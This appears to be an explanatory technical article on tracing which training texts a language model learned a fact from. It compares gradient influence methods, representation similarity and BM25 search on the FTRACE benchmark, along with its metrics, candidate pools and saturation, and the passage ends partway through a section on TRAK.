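# Fact Tracing in Language Models: Small Candidate Pools and Full Pretraining Corpora

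## What fact tracing asks and how it is scored

Fact tracing is the task of finding the training texts from which a language model learned a particular fact. A language model is a neural network that learns by predicting words in a very large body of text, so whatever it outputs about the world must come from that text. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) proposed the task in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* and built the first quantitative benchmark for it. They wanted to trace facts because models produce false statements as well as true ones, and it is often hard to tell where a statement came from. Fact tracing belongs to training data attribution, the family of methods that score training examples by their effect on a model's output. Most earlier attribution work dealt with classifiers and had little to do with facts about the world.

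Tests usually represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example (Carleton College, country, USA). The researchers wrote a sentence template by hand for each of 97 relations. The template for "country" turns this triple into the prompt "Carleton College is located in the following country:", which the model should continue with "USA". The prompt and answer together form the query. A method then ranks a set of texts, called the candidate pool, from the most likely source to the least likely. A text in the pool that states or entails the fact is a supporting passage, and every other text is a distractor.

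Some passages labelled as distractors in a benchmark may well be real sources of the fact. Akyürek and colleagues point out that a model could learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence saying he was born in Honolulu, but their labels mostly cover sentences that state the fact literally.

### Support and influence

Tests of fact tracing often merge two questions: which texts state the fact, and which texts made the model more likely to give the answer. A text supports a fact if a reader could infer the fact from it, regardless of any model. A text has influence if training on it changed the model's probability of the answer, whatever the text is about. Chang and colleagues make the same distinction but call support "attribution".

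The cleanest definition of influence is counterfactual. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, imagine training a second model on everything except document *j* and comparing the two models' responses to query *i*:

$$\mathcal{I}(i,j) = \lVert f_i(\theta) - f_i(\theta_{-j}) \rVert$$

Here θ stands for the original model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), θ₋ⱼ for the parameters after training without the document, and *f* for the response. The double bars denote the size of the difference.

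A page can support a fact but have little influence on the model's answer, or the reverse. Suppose a thousand web pages say that Carleton College is in the USA. Each supports the fact but has almost no influence on its own, because deleting it would hardly change the model's answer. Many pages about other American colleges could together make "USA" a good guess, even if none of them mentions Carleton.

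Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, found something like this in a small model they trained on English Wikipedia. Of the ten sentences that an influence estimate ranked highest for each fact, about 66% named only one of the fact's two entities, and 19% named both. That could mean that the model relies on loose associations or that the estimate is poor, and we can't tell which from the ranking alone. Testing this requires changing the training and examining the model again. One way is to delete the top-ranked texts and retrain. Another, which takes much less compute, is the tail-patch score, the change in the answer's probability after one extra training step on a retrieved text.

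### Three families of method

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) sorts methods by whether they use the model's gradients, its internal states, a separate embedding model (a network that turns texts into vectors for comparison) or plain word overlap. The three most important families for fact tracing are gradient methods, methods that compare internal representations, and the word-search formula BM25.

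Gradient methods start from the loss *L(z, θ)*, a number that is high when the model finds text *z* improbable. The gradient *g(z)* is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter grows. Training on *z* moves the parameters a small step η against the gradient, from θ to θ − η*g(z)*. To a first approximation, that step lowers the loss on a query *q* by η times the dot product of the two gradients. Drop the constant and the simplest influence score remains:

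$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{dot}}(z,q) = g(q)^{\top} g(z)$$

The formula multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. A large positive score means a training step on *z* would move the parameters in a direction that also makes the answer more probable. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds up this score over several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. A single late checkpoint can be misleading because the gradient for a fact shrinks towards zero once the model has learned it.

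Some texts have large gradients whatever the query, and they crowd the top of every ranking. The cosine form removes this advantage by dividing by the length of each gradient, so that only direction counts:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\cos}(z,q) = \frac{g(q)^{\top} g(z)}{\lVert g(q)\rVert \, \lVert g(z)\rVert}$$

Sindlinger and colleagues found that 22% of the top sentences in their rankings were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to the normalisation, which gives a single mention of a name more weight when the text around it is very short.

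The third form puts a matrix between the two gradients:

$$\mathcal{I}_{H}(z,q) = g(q)^{\top} H^{-1} g(z)$$

*H* is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It records how the slope for one parameter changes as another parameter moves. Removing *z* from a training set of *n* texts shifts the best parameters by roughly *H*⁻¹*g(z)*/*n*, and multiplying that shift by *g(q)* gives the resulting rise in the query's loss. The inverse shrinks the shift in directions where the loss curves steeply, because the other texts keep the parameters from moving far, and enlarges it in flat directions, where one text can move them a long way. The dot product estimates the effect of a single training step on *z*, while the inverse-Hessian form, known as the "influence function", estimates the effect of retraining without *z*. Akyürek and colleagues define the score as the change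 in loss when *z* gains weight, so their formula has a minus sign and helpful texts score below zero.

In an invented model with two parameters, the three scores can rank the same texts differently. The query and text A both have the gradient (1, 2), and text B has the gradient (10, 0). The dot product is 5 for A and 10 for B, so B ranks first only because its gradient is large. The cosine is 1.00 for A and 0.45 for B. If the loss curves four times as steeply along the first parameter as along the second, so that *H* has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the inverse-Hessian score is 4.25 for A and 2.5 for B.

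The inverse-Hessian form has the best theory behind it, but language models violate most of its assumptions. The derivation requires a model at a true minimum of its loss, and Sindlinger and colleagues note that developers rarely train neural networks that far. The usual fixes make the formula computable, but it then no longer estimates exactly the effect of leaving a text out. Even an exact leave-one-out score depends heavily on the randomness of retraining and can miss texts that matter only as a group. The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters also has 10¹⁸ entries, so every study at this scale uses an approximation.

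Methods based on internal representations skip the loss altogether. As a model reads a text, each layer produces vectors of activations, and averaging them over the words gives one vector *h(z)* for the whole text. The score is the cosine between the vectors of text and query:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{rep}}(z,q) = \frac{h(q)^{\top} h(z)}{\lVert h(q)\rVert \, \lVert h(z)\rVert}$$

A high score means that the model processes the two texts similarly. The formula does not refer to training, so using it to measure influence assumes that the model also learned similar things from texts it processes similarly.

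BM25 does not use the model at all. It is a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. Anders and colleagues use the version from the search library Lucene, which comes to:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d) = \sum_{w \in q} \text{IDF}(w)\cdot\frac{f(w,d)}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avg}}\right)+f(w,d)}$$

$$\text{IDF}(w) = \log\left(1+\frac{N-n_w+0.5}{n_w+0.5}\right)$$

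The sum runs over the words of the query, counting repeats. *N* is the number of documents and *n*<sub>w</sub> the number that contain word *w*, so IDF is large for rare words. In a pool of a million documents, a name that occurs in 50 of them gets a weight of about 9.9, and a word like "country", if it occurs in 100,000, gets 2.3. The fraction grows with *f(w,d)*, the number of times the word occurs in the document, but each further occurrence adds less. In a document of average length, with *k*₁ at 1.2, one occurrence gives 0.45, two give 0.63 and ten give 0.89. The constant *b* sets how strongly the formula lowers the scores of documents that are longer than average.

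Two features of BM25 matter for every comparison with gradient methods. First, the search query in Akyürek and colleagues' tests contains the words of both the prompt and the answer, so a passage with both "Carleton" and "USA" ranks high, and any wording overlap between queries and supporting passages helps BM25. Second, the ranking is the same for every model, including one that never saw the texts. BM25 can therefore find passages that support a fact, but it can't identify which of a hundred such passages changed a given model.

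Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models (models trained further on a small dataset). Rankings from different families of methods agreed little, and how much they agreed depended on the task but hardly on the model. Similar benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that two methods point to the same texts.

### MRR and recall@k

Most studies score a ranking by where the supporting passages land in it. Mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, takes the rank of the first supporting passage for each query, divides one by it, and averages over the set of queries *Q*:

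$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_q}$$

Recall@k measures how much of the support appears in the top *k* places, but it is calculated in two ways. Chang and colleagues use the share of queries with at least one supporting passage in the top ten. Judging by their figures, Akyürek and colleagues seem to use the share of all supporting passages that appear in the top ten. In one of their tests, supporting passages filled 99.5% of a method's top-ten places, but its recall@10 was 8% because each query had far more than ten supporting passages.

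Three queries with invented ranks show how far the two definitions can diverge.

| Query and answer | Ranks of the supporting passages | One divided by the first rank | At least one in the top 10 | Share of them in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carleton College, country: USA | 1, 3, 12, 50 | 1.00 | yes | 2 of 4 |
| Port Selwyn, river: Marrow | 4, 40 | 0.25 | yes | 1 of 2 |
| Ada Brandt, birthplace: Uppsala | 25 | 0.04 | no | 0 of 1 |
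| Average | | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The same ranking has a recall@10 of 0.67 or 0.33 depending on the definition, so recall figures from different studies are comparable only where the definitions match. MRR depends only on the rank of the first supporting passage. Both measures give credit only for supporting passages, so a method that ranked the most influential texts first would get no credit for those that do not state the fact.

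### Why gradient methods began with small pools

A search engine builds an index once, listing the documents in which each word occurs, and for a new query it reads only the entries for that query's words. Gradient methods cannot narrow the candidates this way, because every text has a gradient, and a text that shares no word with the query may still have a high score. The gradient depends on the whole text and on the current parameters, so scoring requires running the model forwards and backwards over every candidate at every checkpoint in the sum.

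Storing the gradients for later queries is also hard. Akyürek and colleagues used mT5-base, which has 580 million parameters. At four bytes per parameter, one gradient takes up 2.3 gigabytes, and gradients for the 1.56 million training examples in their main dataset would take up about 3.6 petabytes. They chose not to compress the gradients by random projection, which maps each gradient to a much shorter list of numbers and roughly preserves dot products, because a bad result might then have come from the compression rather than the method. Instead, they ranked a few hundred candidates per query, which took about 15 minutes per query on V100 graphics processors. At that rate, ranking the full dataset would have taken about six weeks per query.

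Compressing gradients later made larger candidate pools practical. Chang and colleagues reduce each gradient to 65,536 numbers, save it once and reuse it for every query. Without such a reduction, scoring still requires heavy computation in 2026. Anders and colleagues needed about an hour on 16 V100s to score 100,000 documents for one prompt with an inverse-Hessian method. They estimate that scoring a billion documents for 1,000 prompts would take about 20 days on 1,024 of the newer H200 processors.

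### Four kinds of candidate pool

Studies choose what to rank in one of four ways. The smallest pools hold a few hundred texts per query, as in Akyürek and colleagues' benchmark FTRACE, which combines all the supporting passages with up to 300 chosen distractors. Removing distractors never lowers a supporting passage's rank, so MRR on the small pool is an upper bound on MRR over the full set, as Akyürek and colleagues state. The two scores can differ greatly. A method that ranks a supporting passage above 99.9% of distractors will usually place it first or second among 300, but among 19.6 million, about 19,600 distractors would rank above it.

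A fixed benchmark collection uses the same pool of texts for every query. One example is Chang and colleagues' set of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, labeled with the facts they express. But the model learned from web pages, and it may have learned a fact from a page that is not in the pool. This difference between the pool and the model's training texts is the training mismatch. CATT, a benchmark from *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), avoids this mismatch by fine-tuning a model on invented facts, which it could not have learned from any other text.

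A third option is to sample the pretraining data, the large general corpus on which a model first trains. The sampled texts are real training texts, but those that state the fact being traced may be missing. In a random sample of 100,000 documents from a corpus of four billion, a fact that 1,000 documents in the corpus state has only about a 2.5% chance of appearing. Sindlinger and colleagues address this by drawing five million sentences and then adding the sentences that state each fact. This requires a list of those sentences in advance, which is close to what fact tracing is supposed to produce.

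Only a pool of all the pretraining data avoids both problems. Chang and colleagues searched all 365 million passages of C4, the web corpus they had trained their model on. Nobody has labelled a corpus that large by hand, so they used a second model to judge which of the retrieved passages support the fact, and that model's errors affect the scores.

### What Pythia and OLMo make public

Researchers need access to the full training data to rank it, but most developers keep it private. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) note in *Dolma* that even downloadable models such as Llama 2 and Mistral come without their data. Outside researchers therefore depend on a few fully open model families, chiefly Pythia and OLMo.

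Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, is a set of 16 language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023). Eight were trained on the Pile, a curated collection of English text, and eight on a copy without near-duplicates. Each model has 154 public checkpoints, all models were trained on their data in the same order, and a script reconstructs the exact contents of every training batch. A researcher can therefore look up when a model was trained on a passage and compare the checkpoints before and after. The comparison is coarse, since about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words) separate consecutive checkpoints for most of the run.

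The Pile also differs slightly from Pythia's training data. It holds 334 billion tokens, but the standard models trained on only about 300 billion, so a search of the whole Pile can return a text they never trained on. For this reason, Biderman and colleagues urge researchers to work from the reconstructed training batches. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) warns that a training sequence can contain several unrelated documents, and that the checkpoints of the 2.8-billion-parameter model may not match the published data order.

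OLMo is the open model family of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Its first corpus, Dolma, has three trillion tokens in more than four billion documents, mostly web pages, but also code, Reddit posts, scientific papers, books and Wikipedia. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the later model's intermediate checkpoints, its training code and the data from every stage, including the fine-tuning after pretraining. The pretraining data is available both as a source pool of nine trillion tokens of cleaned text and as Dolma 3 Mix, the roughly six trillion tokens, some of them repeats, on which the models trained. The mix is the right version to search when tracing facts. At that size, computing a gradient for every document is far beyond the budgets described above, but word search is feasible.

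The gradients take less compute to calculate for smaller open models. On 30 November 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, five fully open models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) presents them as a modern suite for the kind of research that has relied on Pythia.

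## FTRACE: a fine-tuned model and a few hundred candidates per fact

Testing a fact-tracing method requires knowing which texts a model learned a fact from, and nobody knows this for a model trained on billions of web pages. Akyürek and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a pretrained model on sentences labelled with the facts they state, and kept only the facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. The sentences that state such a fact are its presumed source, so a good method should rank them first. The benchmark consists of FTRACE-TREx, which uses real facts from Wikipedia, and FTRACE-Synth, which uses invented ones.

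### From sentences to training examples

The sentences in FTRACE-TREx come from TREx, a dataset of the opening summaries of Wikipedia articles. TREx lists the facts in each sentence and marks where the subject and object of each fact occur. For every fact in a sentence, Akyürek and colleagues made two training examples, one with the subject blanked out and one with the object, and trained the model to fill in the blank.

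The *Dataset Card for "FTRACE"* on Hugging Face includes a sentence explaining that the name "Austroasiatic" comes from the Latin words for "south" and "Asia", with a blank in place of "South Asia". The sentence is labeled with two facts, that South Asia is part of Asia and that its continent is Asia, but it states neither outright. Akyürek and colleagues warn that the labels are partly automatic and may contain errors.

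The queries come from LAMA, a set of prompts that Petroni and colleagues built in 2019 to test what language models know. One prompt is "Paul Ehrlich used to work in ____", with the answer "Frankfurt". Every training example labeled with the same fact as the query counts as supporting. Because one sentence yields several examples, Akyürek and colleagues rank whole sentences and give each one the highest score among its examples.

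| | TREx, training | TREx, queries | Synth, training | Synth, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1,560,453 | 31,479 | 3,190,000 | 10,000 |
| Distinct facts | 552,381 | 31,479 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Distinct relations | 488 | 41 | 37 | 37 |
| Distinct subjects | 310,197 | 29,464 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Distinct objects | 49,166 | 2,266 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Facts per example | 8.28 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
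| Supporting examples per query | | 83 | | 62 |

The TREx examples come from 484,408 sentences, according to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, so each sentence appears about three times with different blanks.

The model is mT5-base, which learned by filling in blanks in text from a multilingual web corpus. Before fine-tuning, its three best guesses included the right answer for 24.3% of the queries. Fine-tuning on the TREx examples raised its accuracy to 47.4%. Akyürek and colleagues call a fact "novel" if the right answer was not among the model's three best guesses before fine-tuning but was its first guess afterwards. They scored each method on three random samples of 200 novel facts.

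### The candidate pool

For each query, the pool combines four sets of examples:

- all the supporting examples, so that every method has the chance to find them;
- the 100 examples that BM25 ranks highest, which share many words with the query;
- 100 random examples with the same answer as the query, because gradient methods tend to favour texts with the right answer whatever they say about it;
- 100 random examples from the whole training set.

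BM25's top 100 usually includes some supporting examples, so a pool has somewhat fewer than 300 distractors. With an average of 83 supporting examples, a pool holds fewer than 400 of the 1.56 million examples the model trained on.

### BM25 and the model-based methods on real facts

Akyürek and colleagues tested two methods that use the model. The first, TracIn, compares the gradients of two texts by cosine similarity and sums the results over three checkpoints. They also rescaled each gradient the way Adafactor, the algorithm that trained the model, rescales its updates. The second, Embed, takes the cosine similarity between the two texts' averaged activations. For both methods, they tried many combinations of layers and reported the best, while they ran BM25 with its default settings.

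They ran TracIn on two sets of checkpoints. One set comes from fine-tuning, at 5,000, 10,000 and 30,000 steps. The other comes from early in pretraining, at 5,100, 10,200 and 15,300 steps, before the model had seen any of the fine-tuning examples. The scores below are multiplied by 100, and the figure after ± is the standard deviation across the three samples.

| Method | Model or checkpoints | MRR | Recall@10 |
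|---|---|---|---|
| Any text with the same answer | none | 14.50 ± 0.95 | 10.32 ± 1.54 |
| BM25 | none | 77.55 ± 1.50 | 60.89 ± 2.31 |
| TracIn | fine-tuned | 48.56 ± 4.40 | 56.02 ± 0.67 |
| TracIn | pretrained | 62.38 ± 1.99 | 57.54 ± 1.25 |
| Embed | fine-tuned | 64.29 ± 1.32 | 57.89 ± 1.38 |
| Embed | pretrained | 60.59 ± 1.13 | 54.91 ± 0.32 |
| TracIn plus Embed | fine-tuned | 58.52 ± 3.83 | 61.72 ± 0.08 |
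| TracIn plus Embed | pretrained | 67.66 ± 0.22 | 61.59 ± 1.35 |

Akyürek and colleagues write that BM25 outperforms the model-based methods on both measures, which is true of TracIn and Embed individually. On MRR, BM25 also beats the best combination of the two by almost ten points. On recall@10, however, the two added together score 61.72 or 61.59 against BM25's 60.89. That lead is less than a point, and BM25's score varied by more than two points between samples, so it is best to call this a tie.

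Recall@10 here must be the share of all supporting sentences that reach the top ten. If it were the share of queries with at least one supporting sentence in the top ten, BM25's recall of 60.89 would be too low for its MRR of 77.55. The combined method ties BM25 on recall but clearly loses on MRR, so it finds as much of the support but less often ranks a supporting sentence first.

Much of BM25's advantage comes from matching names. *Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Xiong and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the same study, also measured how high each method ranked the first text with the right relation, answer or subject, using facts that mT5 had learned in pretraining. TracIn scored 80.66 for the relation and 84.54 for the answer, but only 54.80 for the subject, close to its 53.21 for the whole fact. BM25 scored 77.64 for the subject and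 77.75 for the whole fact. Finding the fact therefore depended mostly on finding its subject. Names in TREx take only 1.32 different forms on average, so an exact-word search finds most of them.

For one query, about what instrument Kenneth Leighton plays, TracIn's top three texts are about a former pupil of Leighton Park School, a priest called Kenneth Augustine Bray and a church on Leighton Road. BM25's top three are all versions of one sentence about a piano piece by the composer Kenneth Leighton.

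TracIn's mistakes in this example look like those of a word search, and there is a reason for that. Of all the layers that Akyürek and colleagues tried, the embedding layer worked best. This is the table that turns each word or piece of a word into a vector. Its gradient has one row for each entry in the vocabulary, and a text produces a non-zero row only for the pieces it contains. For this layer, the dot product of two gradients therefore reduces to a sum over the pieces that both texts contain:

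$$g(q)^{\top} g(z) = \sum_{w \,\in\, q \,\cap\, z} g_w(q)^{\top} g_w(z)$$

Here *g*<sub>w</sub> is the row for piece *w*. BM25 also sums over shared words, but it weights each word by its rarity, while TracIn weights it by how similarly a change in the word's vector would affect the two losses. TracIn's weights depend on context, because the gradient passes back through every other layer before reaching the embeddings. Even so, the best gradient method on this benchmark also relies on overlapping wording. Embed also did best with the output of the embedding layer, and Akyürek and colleagues conclude that much of its success comes from similar wording.

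The earlier version also reports that adding TracIn's scores to BM25's raised MRR from 77.75 to 79.65, a gain not much larger than the variation between samples. If TracIn had found many sources that BM25 missed, the gain should have been larger.

### Why a loss on the small pool carries over

Akyürek and colleagues did not rank all 1.56 million examples with TracIn, but they argue that BM25 would also outperform it on the full set. Their argument holds with a small correction.

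A method's MRR is no higher on the full set than on the small pool, because the full set only adds distractors, and TracIn and Embed score each text separately.

That alone does not prove that BM25 wins, because BM25's score might also drop on the full set. It can hardly do so, because the pool includes BM25's own top 100. There are two cases:

- If BM25 has a supporting passage in its top 100, every text that it ranks higher is also in the pool. The rank is the same in both.
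- If it has none there, those 100 texts are all distractors, and the first supporting passage ranks 101st or lower in the pool and in the full set. Both reciprocal ranks lie between 0 and 1/101, so they differ by less than 1/101.

Akyürek and colleagues call the BM25 results exact. Strictly, they are exact to within 1/101 per query, or 0.99 points on the scale of the table. For any other method *m*, this gives:

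$$\text{MRR}_{\text{full}}(m) \le \text{MRR}_{\text{pool}}(m) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{MRR}_{\text{full}}(\text{BM25}) \ge \text{MRR}_{\text{pool}}(\text{BM25}) - \tfrac{1}{101}$$

A method that trails BM25 by more than 0.99 points on the small pool must therefore also trail it on the full set of 1.56 million examples. The best combined method trails by 9.89 points on the small pool, so on these queries it would trail by at least 8.9 points on the full set.

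The scores are for sentences, but BM25's top 100 may be a list of examples, and the Kenneth Leighton query shows that one sentence can fill several places. If the top 100 examples cover only *k* different sentences, the possible error on a query where BM25 misses grows from 1/101 to 1/(*k* + 1). Each miss contributes at most 1/(*k* + 1) to BM25's MRR, so with an MRR of 0.7755, BM25 can have missed on at most a fraction 0.2245(*k* + 1)/*k* of the queries. Multiplying this fraction by the possible error per miss gives a maximum total error of 0.2245/*k*. This is 0.7 points with 30 sentences and 7.5 points with only three, which is still less than the gap of 9.89.

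### What the small pool leaves open

The small pool gives only an upper limit on each gradient method's score, so the order of the methods could change on the full set. Suppose method A ranks a supporting passage first in every pool and method B ranks one second, so that A scores 1.00 and B scores 0.50. If the full set adds 999 distractors that A ranks above its best supporting passage, and none that B ranks above its own, A's score falls to 0.001 and B's stays at 0.50.

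Something similar happened to the gradient method from *TRAK* (2023), which its developers had tested on FTRACE-TREx. When Chang and colleagues reimplemented it, its MRR fell from 0.401 with 300 distractors per query to 0.001 with 19.6 million sentences. On the larger set, a method with much the same corrections as Akyürek and colleagues' TracIn scored 0.300.

A win over BM25 on the small pool would not prove much either. The winning method's score is only an upper limit on its score over the full corpus, whereas BM25's score would be nearly the same there. The choice of distractors also favours the other methods. The pool always contains the 100 texts that BM25 is most likely to rank too highly, but not the equivalent 100 for TracIn. Texts that share few words with the query but have a similar gradient enter the pool only by chance or because they have the same answer.

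For the same reason, the tie on recall@10 is weak evidence that the combined method would match BM25 on the full set. BM25's top ten is the same in the pool and the full set, so its score of 60.89 would not change, while the combined method's 61.7 could only stay the same or fall.

By 2026 the small pool was no longer necessary. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* kept the FTRACE-TREx setup but had each method rank all 1,560,453 training examples.

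### FTRACE-Synth

BM25 has two advantages on FTRACE-TREx that are unrelated to how well a gradient method traces facts. The queries share names with the supporting sentences, and mT5 may have learned some of the facts before fine-tuning. Akyürek and colleagues built FTRACE-Synth to remove both advantages.

FTRACE's synthetic dataset uses 5,000 invented entities, each with a number and four names. Entity 4, for example, can appear as "4-entity", "entity-4", "IV-entity" or "entity-IV". The entities are linked at random through 37 relations from TREx, and each relation is written in two ways. Every training example joins two of the resulting facts. One might state that "entity-2686 was awarded the entity-MMMMDCLIII", while the query asks for the missing entity in "____ given to entity-2686". The pretrained model answered none of the queries correctly, as expected for invented facts, and the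 fine-tuned model answered 81% correctly.

| Method | MRR | Precision@10 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any text with the same answer | 36.47 | 30.43 | 2.45 |
| BM25 | 87.69 | 52.02 | 4.20 |
| TracIn | 100.00 | 99.50 | 8.02 |
| Embed | 99.58 | 97.12 | 7.83 |
| TracIn plus Embed | 100.00 | 98.07 | 7.91 |

Precision@10 is the share of the top ten results that are supporting examples. Together, the precision and recall figures imply about 124 supporting examples per query, twice the 62 that Akyürek and colleagues list for the dataset. With 124 supporting examples, recall@10 can be at most about 8.1%.

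BM25's MRR is higher here than on real facts, although the dataset was supposed to make word search harder. This is probably because there are so many supporting examples. MRR requires only one good match, and a few of the 124 examples are likely to use the same names as the query. Precision better shows the effect of the new wording because it reflects the distractors, which make up nearly half of BM25's top ten.

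TracIn's perfect score on FTRACE-Synth is much better than the 48.56 it got from fine-tuning checkpoints on real facts. This shows that a gradient method can trace facts when the model could only have learned them in fine-tuning. But FTRACE-Synth uses new facts and also varies their wording, and no version of the test changes only one of these, so it is unclear which change helped. An experiment with invented facts under a single name each, or with real facts under many names, could separate the two.

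Akyürek and colleagues note that the score of 100 is also an upper limit. TracIn ranked the supporting texts above fewer than 300 distractors per query, out of more than three million examples, and those distractors may not have included texts that would outrank the supporting ones.

### Saturation

In FTRACE-TREx, the model may have learned a fact before fine-tuning. mT5's pretraining corpus includes all of Wikipedia, so the model had probably read the same sentences already. If it already knew the fact, it had nothing new to learn from them during fine-tuning, and no method could find the fact's source by examining the changes that fine-tuning made. Akyürek and colleagues call this problem saturation.

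The loss function shows why saturation hurts gradient methods in particular. Suppose the answer is a single token to which the model gives probability *p*. The loss is −log *p*, and its slope with respect to the raw score *a* that the network gives the answer is:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = p - 1$$

The slope is −0.98 when the model gives the answer a probability of 2%, and −0.01 when the probability is 99%. The gradients for all the parameters behind that score shrink with the slope. The cosine form scales a tiny gradient back up, but it enlarges the noise by the same factor as the signal.

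Testing only on novel facts was meant to prevent this, but only partly does. A model can fail to rank an answer in its top three guesses and still have learned most of what it needs to produce it. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that the right answer may have been "close to the surface" before fine-tuning. The influence could also be spread across many near-identical sentences in the pretraining corpus, leaving each with only a weak signal.

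The change of format is a further difficulty. During pretraining, mT5 filled several blanks at a time, and it tended to keep producing text when a query had only one. Any of the fine-tuning sentences, on any topic, could have trained it to answer single blanks properly. If that was enough to bring out a fact it had already partly learned, the sentences stating the fact did not change the answer, and a gradient method would be right to rank them low, though the benchmark would count this as a mistake.

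### Why pretraining checkpoints did better

On novel facts, TracIn scored 62.38 with checkpoints from pretraining and 48.56 with checkpoints from fine-tuning. This is surprising because the model is supposed to have learned these facts during fine-tuning. Saturation could explain the difference. Early in pretraining, the model knew few facts, so its loss on the queries was high and the gradients were informative. By the fine-tuning checkpoints, it may already have learned most of the facts.

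Several other results fit this explanation badly. If the gradients faded during fine-tuning, the first fine-tuning checkpoint should do best and the last worst. Used individually, the three checkpoints scored 49.07, 47.30 and 48.69, which shows no trend. The gradients could have faded before the first checkpoint (step 5,000), but no earlier one was tested.

Saturation should be worst for facts that mT5 learned during pretraining, because the model knew them before fine-tuning began. Yet for these facts, Akyürek and colleagues report an MRR of 64.18 with fine-tuning checkpoints and 54.45 with pretraining checkpoints, the reverse of the order for novel facts. They caution against comparing the two groups of facts, since those learned in pretraining have 2.5 times as many supporting examples. That difference could explain why fine-tuning checkpoints do better on one group than on the other,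 but not why they beat pretraining checkpoints on the same queries.

In the earlier version of the study, without the Adafactor rescaling, fine-tuning checkpoints scored 29.49 on facts learned in fine-tuning and 29.16 on facts learned in pretraining. Akyürek and colleagues describe the first score as much better and take it as evidence of saturation, but the difference is smaller than the variation between samples.

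Whether the gradient includes the special token that marks the end of an answer matters more than any of this. The main comparison leaves it out. When Akyürek and colleagues included it, TracIn's MRR fell by 24.77 points to about 38 with pretraining checkpoints and rose by 5.50 points to about 54 with fine-tuning checkpoints, which reversed their order. The drop occurs because the model was pretrained to fill several blanks. After the first answer it predicts another blank, so it gives the end of the answer a low probability in every text. All the gradients then share a large component that is unrelated to the fact. After fine-tuning, the model no longer gives the end of the answer such a low probability.

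The gap between 62.38 and 48.56 is therefore weak evidence about where mT5 learned these facts. The higher score also can't measure what fine-tuning did, because it comes from checkpoints from before fine-tuning started. Akyürek and colleagues describe it as a counterfactual estimate of how much a sentence would have helped if the model had trained on it at that point. A method can do well at that by finding sentences about the same thing as the query, as BM25 also does.

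## Two later studies that reused FTRACE: TRAK and FASTTRACK

Two later studies tested new methods on FTRACE-TREx and came to opposite conclusions about the benchmark. Akyürek and colleagues wanted to find the texts that influenced the model, but their labels record which texts state the fact. *TRAK* (2023) kept the goal of finding influential texts and argued that its gradient method scored low because of the benchmark. *FASTTRACK* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2024) kept the labels and redefined the task as finding texts that support a fact.

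### How TRAK scores a text

TRAK builds on logistic regression, a simple statistical model with a standard formula for the effect of removing one training example. To apply that formula to a language model, TRAK uses the log-odds of the answer. If the model gives the answer a probability *p*, the log-odds *f* and the loss *L* are:

$$f = \log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad L = -\log p = \log\left(1+e^{-f}\right)$$

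The last expression is the loss of a logistic regression with output *f*. TRAK treats *f* as a linear function of the parameters near their trained values, which turns the network into a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients of *f*.

For mT5-small, the model in this test, each gradient has 300 million entries. TRAK shortens it to 4,000 numbers by random projection. Write φ(*z*) for the shortened gradient of text *z*, and Φ for the table that holds the shortened gradients of all training texts, one per row. For a single model, the score is:

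$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{TRAK}}(z,q) = \phi(q)^{\top}\left(\Phi^{\top}\Phi\right)^{-1}\phi(z)\,(1-p_z)$$

The matrix Φ<sup>⊤</sup>Φ replaces the Hessian in the influence function. It is large in directions where many training texts have large gradients, so multiplying by its inverse shrinks the gradient components that most texts share and emphasizes those that distinguish a text. It has 4,000 rows and columns, which is small enough to invert, whereas the full Hessian would have 300 million of each. The factor 1 − *p*<sub>z</sub> lowers the score of texts whose blanks the model already fills confidently.

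Most of TRAK's accuracy comes from the matrix. In a test on pictures of cats and dogs, the researchers used TRAK's scores to predict the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the training data. The rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.50 with the full formula, 0.39 without the confidence factor and 0.06 without the matrix.

TRAK also averages over several models, each trained on a random part of the data. The FTRACE test used ten models. The scores therefore estimate a text's usual effect in this kind of training, rather than its effect on one particular model. Training ten models is practical when fine-tuning a small model but not when pretraining a large one. Checkpoints from fewer runs can partly replace separate models. On another image task, 100 checkpoints from five runs gave a correlation of 0.33, compared with 0.36 for 100 separate models.

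### TRAK's score on the FTRACE labels

The researchers ranked the same kind of pool as Akyürek and colleagues, containing all the supporting texts for a fact and 300 distractors. TRAK reached an MRR of 0.42, TracIn 0.09 and BM25 0.77.

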